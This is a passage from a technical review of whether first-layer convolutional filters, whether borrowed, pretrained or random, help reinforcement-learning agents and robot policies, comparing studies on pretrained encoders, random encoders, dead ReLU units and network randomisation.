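The fixed layers were trained on the same robot and the same objects, so a change of robot or scene can't explain the gap. Locating an object to within about a centimetre was evidently too easy to produce all the visual features the robot needed, since several of these tasks tolerate errors of only a few millimetres. However, the comparison covers three layers at once, and the necessary changes may all have been in the second and third.

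These policies also show how a later step can make up for imprecise filters. After the third convolutional layer, a "spatial softmax" turns each filter's map of responses into a single point in the image. If *a* is the response of filter *c* at row *i* and column *j*, the point *f* is a weighted average of all positions:

$$f_c=\sum_{i,j}\frac{e^{a_c(i,j)}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{a_c(i',j')}}\,(x_{ij},\,y_{ij})$$

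With 32 filters, the layer reduces 380,192 responses to 64 coordinates. If a filter's response is 10 to the target and 7 to a similar object nearby, the second object gets only e⁻³, or about a twentieth, of the target's weight. A policy that uses this layer can therefore ignore some distractors that its filters respond to quite strongly, so its success near a distractor does not prove that the filters are selective.

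Levine and colleagues also trained the control layers alone before training all the layers together, because large errors from untrained control layers made the convolutional layers lose useful features. Sabatelli and Geurts later suspected the same problem in game-playing agents that got worse after fine-tuning.

### From a simulated arm to a real one

A simulator can supply far more practice than a physical robot, but its images look different. Rusu and colleagues used a simulated Jaco arm that was blocky and did not closely resemble the real one. To transfer what a policy had learned in simulation to the real arm, they used a progressive network. They trained one column in simulation to reach for a target, froze it, and then trained a much smaller new column on the real arm. The new column had eight first-layer filters of its own.

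They set the initial weights so that the combined network initially behaved exactly like the simulated policy. In the output layer, they copied the weights on the old column's features and set the weights on the new column's features to zero. The robot earned one point for each time step its palm was within 10 cm of the target, and an attempt lasted at most 50 steps.

Training in simulation took about 50 million steps, which ran in a day on a computer cluster. Rusu and colleagues estimated that the same training would have taken 53 days on the real arm. The progressive network reached 34 points per attempt after about 60,000 steps, or four hours, on the real arm. The researchers considered any score above 30 good. Fine-tuning the network trained in simulation on the real arm gave a lower score, and networks that started from random weights never scored a point.

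This large advantage is hard to credit to the filters. A network that never earns a reward gets no information about where the target is, so it cannot learn good filters, however easy they are to learn. The simulated column solved this by supplying sensible movements from the start. Even movements that ignored the camera would have earned some reward, because a palm held just above the middle of the 40 by 30 cm target area is within 10 cm of about 26 per cent of the possible target positions. The study also did not measure whether the final policy relied on the old filters or the eight new ones.

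A further experiment isolates vision somewhat better. Rusu and colleagues moved the target along the table with a small motor and added a third column that received the arm's joint readings but no image, so all visual information had to come from the two older, frozen columns. The second of these had learned to reach for a stationary target on the real arm. The new network reached full performance almost immediately, whereas a network that learned the moving-target task in its second column needed 50,000 steps.

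The old filters were therefore sufficient for a new task on a real robot, without adding new ones. Movements that the second column had learned may still explain much of the third column's head start. The task was also visually simple. The arm, the camera and the red target all stayed the same, so a filter that detected only this target could have been sufficient.

Rusu and colleagues varied the scene's appearance in simulation by changing its colours or the camera's perspective by a small or large amount. They trained 300 networks for each change and found that progressive networks scored higher than fine-tuned ones and were less sensitive to the training settings. But a progressive network adds a new column of layers, which can learn its own filters for the new colours. To test whether the old filters were good enough, one would have to withhold the image from the new column.

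### Which layer of a photograph-trained encoder suits control?

Filters can also be learned from photographs, without a robot. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) froze encoders trained on photographs, then trained policies to imitate expert behaviour using the encoders' outputs. The tasks included walking, manipulating objects with a simulated hand, and finding a location in realistic indoor scenes. Policies that used outputs from suitable layers could perform as well as policies given the exact state of the simulation, even though the encoder had not been trained on images from these simulators.

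The best stage of the encoder depended on the task. For walking and manipulation, outputs from the third of its five stages worked better than those from the fourth or fifth, while for navigation the fifth worked best. This may be because controlling a hand requires exact positions, while finding a room requires recognising objects such as walls and furniture. Combining outputs from all three stages worked well for all of these tasks.

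These "early" features come from well beyond the first layer, however. The encoder was a ResNet-50, whose third stage ends after 22 convolutional layers if the stages follow the usual numbering. Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested features from earlier layers and used reinforcement learning. They froze a ResNet-18 trained to label ImageNet photographs and compared the outputs of its four main stages. Each stage has four convolutional layers, and one more layer comes before the first stage. The scores appear to come from tests in which the scene's colours changed after training.

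| Task | After 5 convolutional layers | After 9 | After 13 | After 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 840 | 884 | 845 | 306 |
| Cheetah-run | 366 | 369 | 294 | 111 |
| Walker-stand | 953 | 964 | 957 | 625 |

The second stage scored highest in each task, but the first was so close that their ranking is uncertain. The last stage scored far worse. Much of the information that helps with control must therefore be available within the photograph classifier's first five layers, and much of it disappears or becomes hard to use by the last stage.

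Neither study used the first layer's output alone, but both indirectly support reusing that layer's filters. All later features depend on the first layer, so its filters must have kept the information that the successful policies used. But this is not evidence that these filters work better than others.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the frozen encoder worked well with unfamiliar backgrounds. When a moving video replaced the background in Walker-walk, their policy scored 600, compared with 377 for the best method that trained its own encoder. Fine-tuning the photograph-trained encoder on the task lowered the score to 455, apparently because reward from a single unchanging scene made the encoder more specific to that scene.

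"Frozen" needs a qualification here, because one operation in the encoder kept adapting. After each convolution, a ResNet applies batch normalisation. If *y* is a filter's output, the network computes

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's outputs, and γ and β are learned constants. Networks normally keep using the μ and σ from training, but Yuan and colleagues recalculated them for the test images and found that this improved performance in the hardest scenes.

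The formula suggests why this helps. If dimmer light halves all of a filter's outputs, their mean and standard deviation halve too, so *z* stays the same. With the old mean and standard deviation, *z* would change, and the ReLU might set the filter's outputs to zero. The same filter weights can therefore tolerate lighting changes in one network but not in another. When a policy fails in dim light, the cause may be how the network scales its filters' outputs rather than the weights themselves.

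The choice of pretraining also matters. Parisi and colleagues compared encoders trained to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph, which differed in cropping, colour or both. Encoders trained with cropping alone did as well as or better than those trained with all the alterations, while those trained with colour changes alone did worse in most tasks. Training an encoder to ignore colour is therefore of doubtful value for control, where colour may identify the target.

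### When training from scratch does as well

A high score with reused filters shows an advantage only if they are compared fairly with filters trained from scratch. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had used weak baselines. They trained small convolutional networks with four to six layers from scratch, shifting each training image by a small random amount, a common technique in reinforcement learning. They compared these networks with three large frozen encoders trained on photographs or videos of people. The table shows success rates for policies that learned from demonstrations, with the best of the three frozen encoders reported for each task.

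| Task | From scratch | From scratch, with random shifts | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen, simulated hand | 22.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Move a ball, simulated hand | 16.9% | 51.4% | 47.5% |
| Reach, real robot | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Pick up an object, real robot | 25% | 55% | 35% |

Neither approach wins consistently on the simulated hand when the shifts are used, although pretrained encoders appear far better without them. The lack of a consistent winner is stronger evidence than it looks, because choosing the best of three encoders for each task favours pretraining. The results on the real robot are less precise, because they come from 20 attempts in each of two training runs.

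The shifts probably did little for the first layer directly. Moving an image by a few pixels hardly changes the colours and edges within its patches, so first-layer filters receive much the same input. Shifting does prevent later layers from memorising where things appear. If so, the networks without shifts failed mainly for reasons unrelated to their first-layer filters, and the fact that pretrained encoders outperformed them is not evidence that the pretrained filters were better.

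Fine-tuning led to a similar reversal. R3M, one of the frozen encoders, averaged 64.0 per cent success on the simulated-hand tasks. Fine-tuning it lowered this to 55.5 per cent without random shifts and raised it to 80.5 per cent with them. A network trained from scratch with shifts reached 63.1 per cent, so R3M had a clear advantage only when it was fine-tuned with shifts.

The two studies, which share two researchers, seem to disagree about robustness. Hansen and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch on strongly altered images coped better with new colours and video backgrounds than any of their frozen encoders. Yuan and colleagues found that their encoder coped better than a network trained that way. However, Yuan and colleagues took features from the middle of the encoder, kept updating its normalisation, and also trained the policy on altered images. Hansen and colleagues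 used each encoder as its developers had proposed, and their clearest comparison trained policies by imitation rather than by reward. Any general conclusion about filters learned from photographs would need to account for these differences.

Later comparisons also gave mixed results. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (2023) tested 14 pretrained encoders and found that how well an encoder works depends heavily on how the policy learns. In 2026, Dong and colleagues found no single best encoder across four kinds of robot environment, although those pretrained on ImageNet gave more consistent results than others.

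### Generic and task-trained encoders in 2026

Task-trained encoders did much better than generic ones in a game of laser tag between small wheeled robots. In *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game*, Li and Zhao (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a policy that received exact positions, then trained a second policy to imitate it from camera images. The table gives the average number of times per game that a robot kept its laser on an opponent for 15 frames in a row.

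| Encoder | Input | Simulation, training scenes | Simulation, new scenes | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, DINOv2 | Colour image | 17.4 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Frozen, MAE | Colour image | 33.8 | 19.7 | 7.8 |
| Small network trained on the task | Edges | 26.8 | 20.8 | 12.5 |
| Small network trained on the task | Depth | 20.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Small network trained on the task | Depth and robot locations | 36.0 | 33.0 | 29.9 |

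Li and Zhao suggest that the frozen encoders did badly because they were not tailored to the task. The table does not establish this, since all the frozen encoders and none of the trained ones received colour images. In the training scenes, the frozen MAE encoder beat the small networks that received only edges or depth. Its performance dropped more in new scenes, which could be because its filters were frozen, but also because colour images vary more.

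An edge image already contains what people usually expect a first layer to extract, because a fixed rule has detected the edges in advance, but this was not enough to play well. Opponents were red and teammates white, a difference that a depth image discards. When a separate detector marked the locations of both teammates and opponents, the small network's score on real robots rose from 10.1 to 29.9. The policy therefore needed to distinguish teammates from opponents as well as locate surfaces and outlines, and general edge detectors alone cannot make that distinction.

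In their 2026 study of compact robot policies, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal inputs by comparing the same pretrained transformer encoder with and without fine-tuning. Freezing the encoder sharply lowered success on the LIBERO tasks. To find out why, they tested how well its features predicted information relevant to the robot's actions. The features explained 81 per cent of the variation in that information after fine-tuning, but 24 per cent when the encoder was frozen.

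Exposure to robot images may not be enough to produce this improvement. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) describes a pretrained vision transformer that was trained further on robot videos, without information about what the robot should do. Its score on a test of motor information fell from 0.315 to 0.233. This result comes from a single run and a different test, so it is only loosely comparable with that of Chen and colleagues. But it suggests that fine-tuning helped their policies because the encoder learned from the actions, and not merely because it adapted to robot images.

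### How much does robot training change the early layers?

If fine-tuning greatly improved the policy but barely changed the first layer, that would be good evidence that the first-layer filters were already suitable. No study appears to have measured this directly in an image encoder, although it would only require comparing the first-layer weights before and after training on a robot.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of OpenVLA, a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions. Given the same images, their activations differed mainly in the last third of their 32 layers and were almost the same in the earlier ones. But these layers appear to belong to the language model that receives the image encoder's output, not to the encoder. Both versions had also trained on robot tasks, so the comparison would miss any change they shared. The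 paper also averaged each layer's activations over 50 images before comparing them, which could hide differences in how the models respond to individual images.

However, a result from *RepSAM* (2026) seems to suggest that early layers transfer poorly from ordinary images to robot images. The paper compares how SAM, a model that outlines objects in images, responds to the two kinds of image. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.41 in the first ten of SAM's 32 layers, but 0.79 to 0.83 in the last ten. *RepSAM* concludes that the early layers encode fundamentally different low-level features for the two kinds of image, and lets these layers adapt the most.

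That conclusion goes too far, because the same filters processed both sets of images. A filter for vertical edges may respond all over a photograph of a forest but only at the sides of a cup on a bare table, yet it detects the same feature in both images and may be useful for both. The similarity measure is also designed to compare responses to the same inputs, and a photograph has no natural counterpart among the robot images. Low similarity in the early layers would justify retraining them only if doing so improved the robot's performance more than retraining later layers did.

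## Untrained filters as a control

Most of the experiments in the previous two sections compared borrowed filters with filters trained from scratch. To find out whether borrowed filters work because of what they learned, researchers also need a control with untrained filters, such as the random filters in the Pong agents from the first section.

Random filters can support learning because their output still changes when, for example, a ball enters the patch. To check how much information survives, Norton fitted linear models that predict the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong from the 3,136 outputs of a random Atari encoder. On held-out screens, these models explained between 83.2 and 98.5 per cent of the variation in position.

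Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models*, reported a state-of-the-art score on a popular reinforcement-learning task using a random convolutional network. A later account, *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing* (2019), identifies the task as a car-racing game and explains that training changed only the matrix that turned the network's outputs into actions. It adds that the same random layers can be used for other tasks without further training, because their weights do not depend on any task. Passing a reuse test is therefore not enough to make filters general, since random filters can pass one too.

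### Expert play with a random encoder

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier of Norton's two 2026 papers, reports that the five Pong agents with random encoders finished with scores between 16.3 and 20.1 out of 21. They took between 44.6 and 124.5 million steps to reach an average score of zero, whereas agents with trained encoders took fewer than 5 million. The figure of "at least 8.9 times as many steps" therefore describes the fastest of the five, and the slowest needed at least 24.9 times as many.

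In Breakout, three agents with random encoders scored 221, 303 and 351 after 400, 853 and 777 million steps, respectively. An agent with a trained encoder scored 388, but it trained for 2 billion steps and used a different implementation of the algorithm, so the difference in score does not precisely measure the value of trained filters.

These Breakout scores also come from games without sticky actions. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When Norton tested the agents with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, the three scores fell to 130, 26 and 26, while the agent with the trained encoder still scored 298. Unlike the other three, that agent had learned to play with sticky actions. But three more agents with random encoders, which learned to play as sticky actions gradually became more frequent, reached only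 49 to 63. The high scores may therefore depend partly on the game being predictable.

Results with random encoders also vary a lot from run to run. In one set of Pong experiments, about a quarter of the random encoders supported any learning. Norton then changed how the policy's output layer was initialised and retested 15 of the same encoders. Four of them had supported learning before and four did this time, with no overlap. If the quality of the random filters had decided the outcome, the same encoders should have succeeded both times. Chance alone would produce no overlap about a quarter of the time. A control with a single random encoder can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with its filters.

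### Why units die after a random encoder

Norton's second paper traces much of the slow learning in Pong to the layer that receives the encoder's output. Only 3 to 6 of this layer's 64 ReLU units were still alive after 50 million steps. The dead units output zero for every screen and receive no error signal, so ordinary training cannot revive them.

Whether units die depends largely on the *offset* of their inputs. Each screen gives the layer a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The offset is the distance from zero to the centre of all these points, divided by their spread:

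$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}$$

μ is the list of average inputs and σᵢ² is the variance of input *i* from screen to screen. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs. The first comes from a bright background and is always 10. The second depends on where the ball is, and is 0 on half the screens and 1 on the rest. The centre is (10, 0.5), the spread is 0.5, and the offset is about 20. A unit with weights (−0.1, 0.5) and no bias gets a total of −1 or −0.5, both negative, so it is dead even though its second weight would let it detect the ball. After subtracting the average inputs, the totals are −0.25 and 0.25, and the unit responds to the ball.

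Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out this mechanism for networks that researchers use to interpret other networks. A unit with weights *w* receives

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

and only the second term depends on the particular input *x*. With a large offset, the first term dominates, so most units are either always on or always off. For random starting weights, they estimate the share of dead units as

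$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 examples. The median offset that Norton measured for random encoders in Pong was 27.54, for which the formula gives 44 per cent, or 28 of the 64 units. If it holds for these agents, about half of the losses must occur later, during training. One reason may be that each unit has 3,136 inputs. A training step changes each weight only slightly, but if all the changes push the total in the same direction, a single step can switch the unit off for every screen.

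The output of a random encoder has roughly the same offset as the screens it receives. Its weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so on average it amplifies the constant and changing parts of the screen equally. In Pong, the background is bright and only about 6 per cent of the pixel values change appreciably, so the raw pixels have an offset of 25.05. The offset is 3.34 in Breakout and 1.61 in Space Invaders, which has a dark background and many moving objects.

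The number of live units follows the same order. Norton's first paper reported 1 to 11 in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders, and interpreted the number as a measure of each game's complexity. The second paper withdraws that interpretation, because the number in Pong depends on the offset even when the game and the encoder stay the same.

### Subtracting the average screen

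To lower the offset, Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen before it entered the encoder, a step called centring. In the main experiment, Norton trained six networks in four settings each. Every run started from the same weights and lasted 50 million steps, without sticky actions. The table shows the range across the six networks.

| Encoder | Screens | Pong, million steps to a score of 18 | Pong, live units of 64 | Breakout, average training score |
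|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | Unaltered | Not reached | 3–6 | 15–27 |
| Random, frozen | Centred | 3.3–4.6 | 59–63 | 21–24 |
| Trained | Unaltered | 2.8–4.6 | 63–64 | 219–241 |
| Trained | Centred | 1.7–2.3 | 64 | 226–254 |

In Pong, centring the screens removed almost all of the disadvantage that random filters had relative to trained ones on unaltered screens. Norton repeated both settings twice more, and in all 18 runs with random encoders and centred screens, the agents reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps. Agents with trained encoders and centred screens were 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. However, that comparison uses single runs, and repeated runs of one setting differed by a factor of up to 1.8.

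Centring the input by subtracting the average screen is equivalent to giving each first-layer filter a different bias at each position without changing its weights. If *x* is a patch of the screen, *m* is the same patch of the average screen and *w* is the filter's weights, the filter's weighted sum on the centred patch is *w*·(*x* − *m*) = *w*·*x* − *w*·*m*. In Pong, random weights with suitable biases worked almost as well as trained filters, so the shapes that filters learn in training can't be essential there. The evolutionary Atari agents had already provided similar evidence by playing some games well with irregular filters.

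It also suggests that trained encoders may owe part of their advantage to removing the constant background. All twelve trained encoders that received unaltered screens, six in each game, lowered their offset below 2 within about 1.5 million steps. An edge detector whose weights sum to zero would help lower the offset, because it does not respond to an evenly lit surface, however bright. But Norton measured the offset after the third convolutional layer and did not examine which filters had lowered it.

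The experiments do not fully separate the effect of the offset from that of input size, because centring reduces both. Norton did rule out the possibility that centring helps only by changing how the screens look. Adding a fixed vector to the encoder's output, with the screens unaltered, also lowered the offset, and all six Pong agents then reached a score of zero within 25 million steps. With neither change, five of six agents had not reached zero after 50 million steps.

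In Breakout, centring left a gap of more than 200 points. With centring, agents with random encoders reached their first 10 points three to five times sooner, but their average score did not clearly improve. Some of the offset remained, and Norton did not test whether removing the rest would help. Keeping more units alive would probably not be enough on its own. Reducing the learning rate of the layer after the encoder kept 36 to 46 units alive in Breakout, yet the agents scored lower, perhaps because that layer learned too slowly.

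The Breakout gap is much better evidence than the Pong results that training gives the encoder something useful for the game. But the gap reflects the combined effect of all three convolutional layers, so it could come entirely from the second and third.

### Reports that random encoders fail

Chen and colleagues, whose SEER method freezes encoders after they settle early in training, say that a randomly initialised encoder is "ineffective". They did not test this but cite *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2020), so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence.

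Stooke and colleagues trained encoders without reward. Given a screen, the encoder learned to pick out the one that came three steps later from among hundreds of others. They then froze the encoder and trained an agent on its output. In one experiment, they trained the encoder on seven Atari games and the agent on an eighth. Most of these agents did worse than agents whose encoder was trained on the eighth game itself, but they scored much higher than agents with a frozen random encoder.

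Most reuse studies lack this comparison. It indicates that what convolutional layers learn from one set of games can transfer to a visually different set. But it tests the whole encoder rather than the first layer alone, and the filters learned to match screens, so it does not show whether filters learned from reward would transfer equally well.

The poor results of random encoders here are compatible with Norton's expert players for several reasons, including the choice of game. Pong has an unusually large offset and few moving objects, so a simple correction can make a random encoder usable. In Breakout, Stooke and colleagues found that a random encoder responded mostly to the bricks, while a fully trained agent's encoder responded mostly near the ball. Centring removes the average picture of the bricks but not the changes as bricks disappear, and those changes may drown out the signal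 from a ball of only a few pixels.

Training length also matters. Norton's Pong agents with random encoders would have looked like failures if training had stopped at 10 million steps, but they reached expert play by 200 million. Stooke and colleagues also used sticky actions with a probability of 0.25, under which Norton's random encoders did much worse in Breakout.

Preprocessing is a less certain explanation. Stooke and colleagues ran their agents with and without normalising the encoder's output, which should reduce a large offset, and saw no difference. If that check included the random encoders, dead units were probably not the main problem with those encoders in these games. The layer after the encoder also had 512 units rather than 64, so more of them could die before the agent had too few left.

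A random control can therefore be too weak as well as too strong. If the borrowed filters have a small offset and the random ones a large offset, the borrowed filters may perform better only because they keep the next layer active. The frozen random column in the progressive networks, which helped less than a trained column in versions of Pong, may have been too weak a control for this reason. A fair comparison would centre the inputs in both cases, use several random encoders, and measure learning speed as well as final score.

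### Redrawing a random layer during training

An agent with a frozen random encoder can adapt its later layers to that encoder's particular filters. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by placing a random convolutional layer with 3 by 3 pixel filters in front of an ordinary policy network and drawing new weights for the layer at every training iteration. The layer's output has the same size as the image, so the policy receives a picture with the same layout but distorted colours and textures. One time in ten, the image passes through unchanged.

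Suppose the random layer's first output channel is 0.2 times red minus 0.9 times green plus 0.4 times blue, ignoring neighbouring pixels. A pure red ball then has a value of 0.2 in that channel. When the layer's weights are redrawn, the value might become −0.7. A learned filter that detects the ball by a fixed amount of red would stop working. However, two objects of the same colour would still have the same value as each other, and the ball's border would usually remain visible.

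Lee and colleagues also penalised the policy if its last hidden layer, *h*, responded differently to the original and the distorted image:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}\big(f(s;\phi)\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left\|h\big(f(s;\phi)\big)-h(s)\right\|^2$$

Here *f* is the random layer with weights φ, and the penalty strength β was 0.002. The penalty resembles that of Slaoui and colleagues, but the distortion comes from random filters and requires no access to the simulator. During testing, the policy averaged its action probabilities over ten random layers.

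The table shows results in scenes with unfamiliar colours and textures, averaged over three runs. The agents with domain randomisation trained on 16 scenes in the maze and 25 in the robot task, while the others trained on one scene.

| Task | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | Network randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, new backgrounds | 34.6% | – | 78.1% |
| DeepMind Lab maze, new walls and floors | 55.4 points | 218.3 points | 358.2 points |
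| Simulated robot lifting a block, new tables and blocks | 59.2 points | 168.8 points | 356.8 points |

The CoinRun agents trained on a single level with one background, where the ordinary agent succeeded every time. The best of the other methods, randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation, raised success on new backgrounds to only 43.1 per cent. The random layer without the penalty achieved 76.7 per cent, so the penalty contributed little. In a test with 500 training levels, network randomisation reached 58.7 per cent on unfamiliar themes, compared with 39.8 per cent for a method that covers parts of the image with coloured boxes.

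The comparison with domain randomisation is less reliable. In the robot task, the three domain-randomised runs had a standard deviation of 155.8 points, almost as large as their average. These runs also used a fixed set of scenes, whereas Dai and colleagues changed the colours and textures at every time step.

The network-randomised agents also did well in their training scenes, so these tasks evidently do not require exact colours and textures, even though ordinary agents come to depend on them. The higher Lee and colleagues placed the random layer in the network, the less often agents succeeded in unfamiliar scenes. This fits the idea that much of the overfitting is to low-level features, although a random layer higher up may also disrupt more of what the network has learned.

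But the policy's own first layer still learned from reward, and it may have learned filters that tolerate the distortions particularly well. Lee and colleagues did not examine those filters, so their results do not show that the choice of first-layer filters is unimportant.

Such filters also may not suit every task. Lee and colleagues expect their method to fail when an agent must collect one object and avoid another that differs only in colour. The agent succeeded when they tested it with gold and silver coins in CoinRun, but it could distinguish them by location instead. They also argue that an agent should still be able to match coloured keys to doors, since equal colours stay equal after the distortion. Reaching for a red ball beside a blue one is harder, because the agent must identify which ball is red.

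None of these reinforcement-learning studies kept only the first layer random while training the layers after it. Norton froze all three convolutional layers, and Lee and colleagues added a random layer before a trained one. The closest evidence comes from Yosinski and colleagues, whose image classifiers dropped quickly in accuracy with one or two frozen random layers. Those classifiers distinguished hundreds of kinds of objects in colour photographs, while Norton's agents played simple games in greyscale. Trained first-layer filters may therefore matter more as the images and the task become more demanding.
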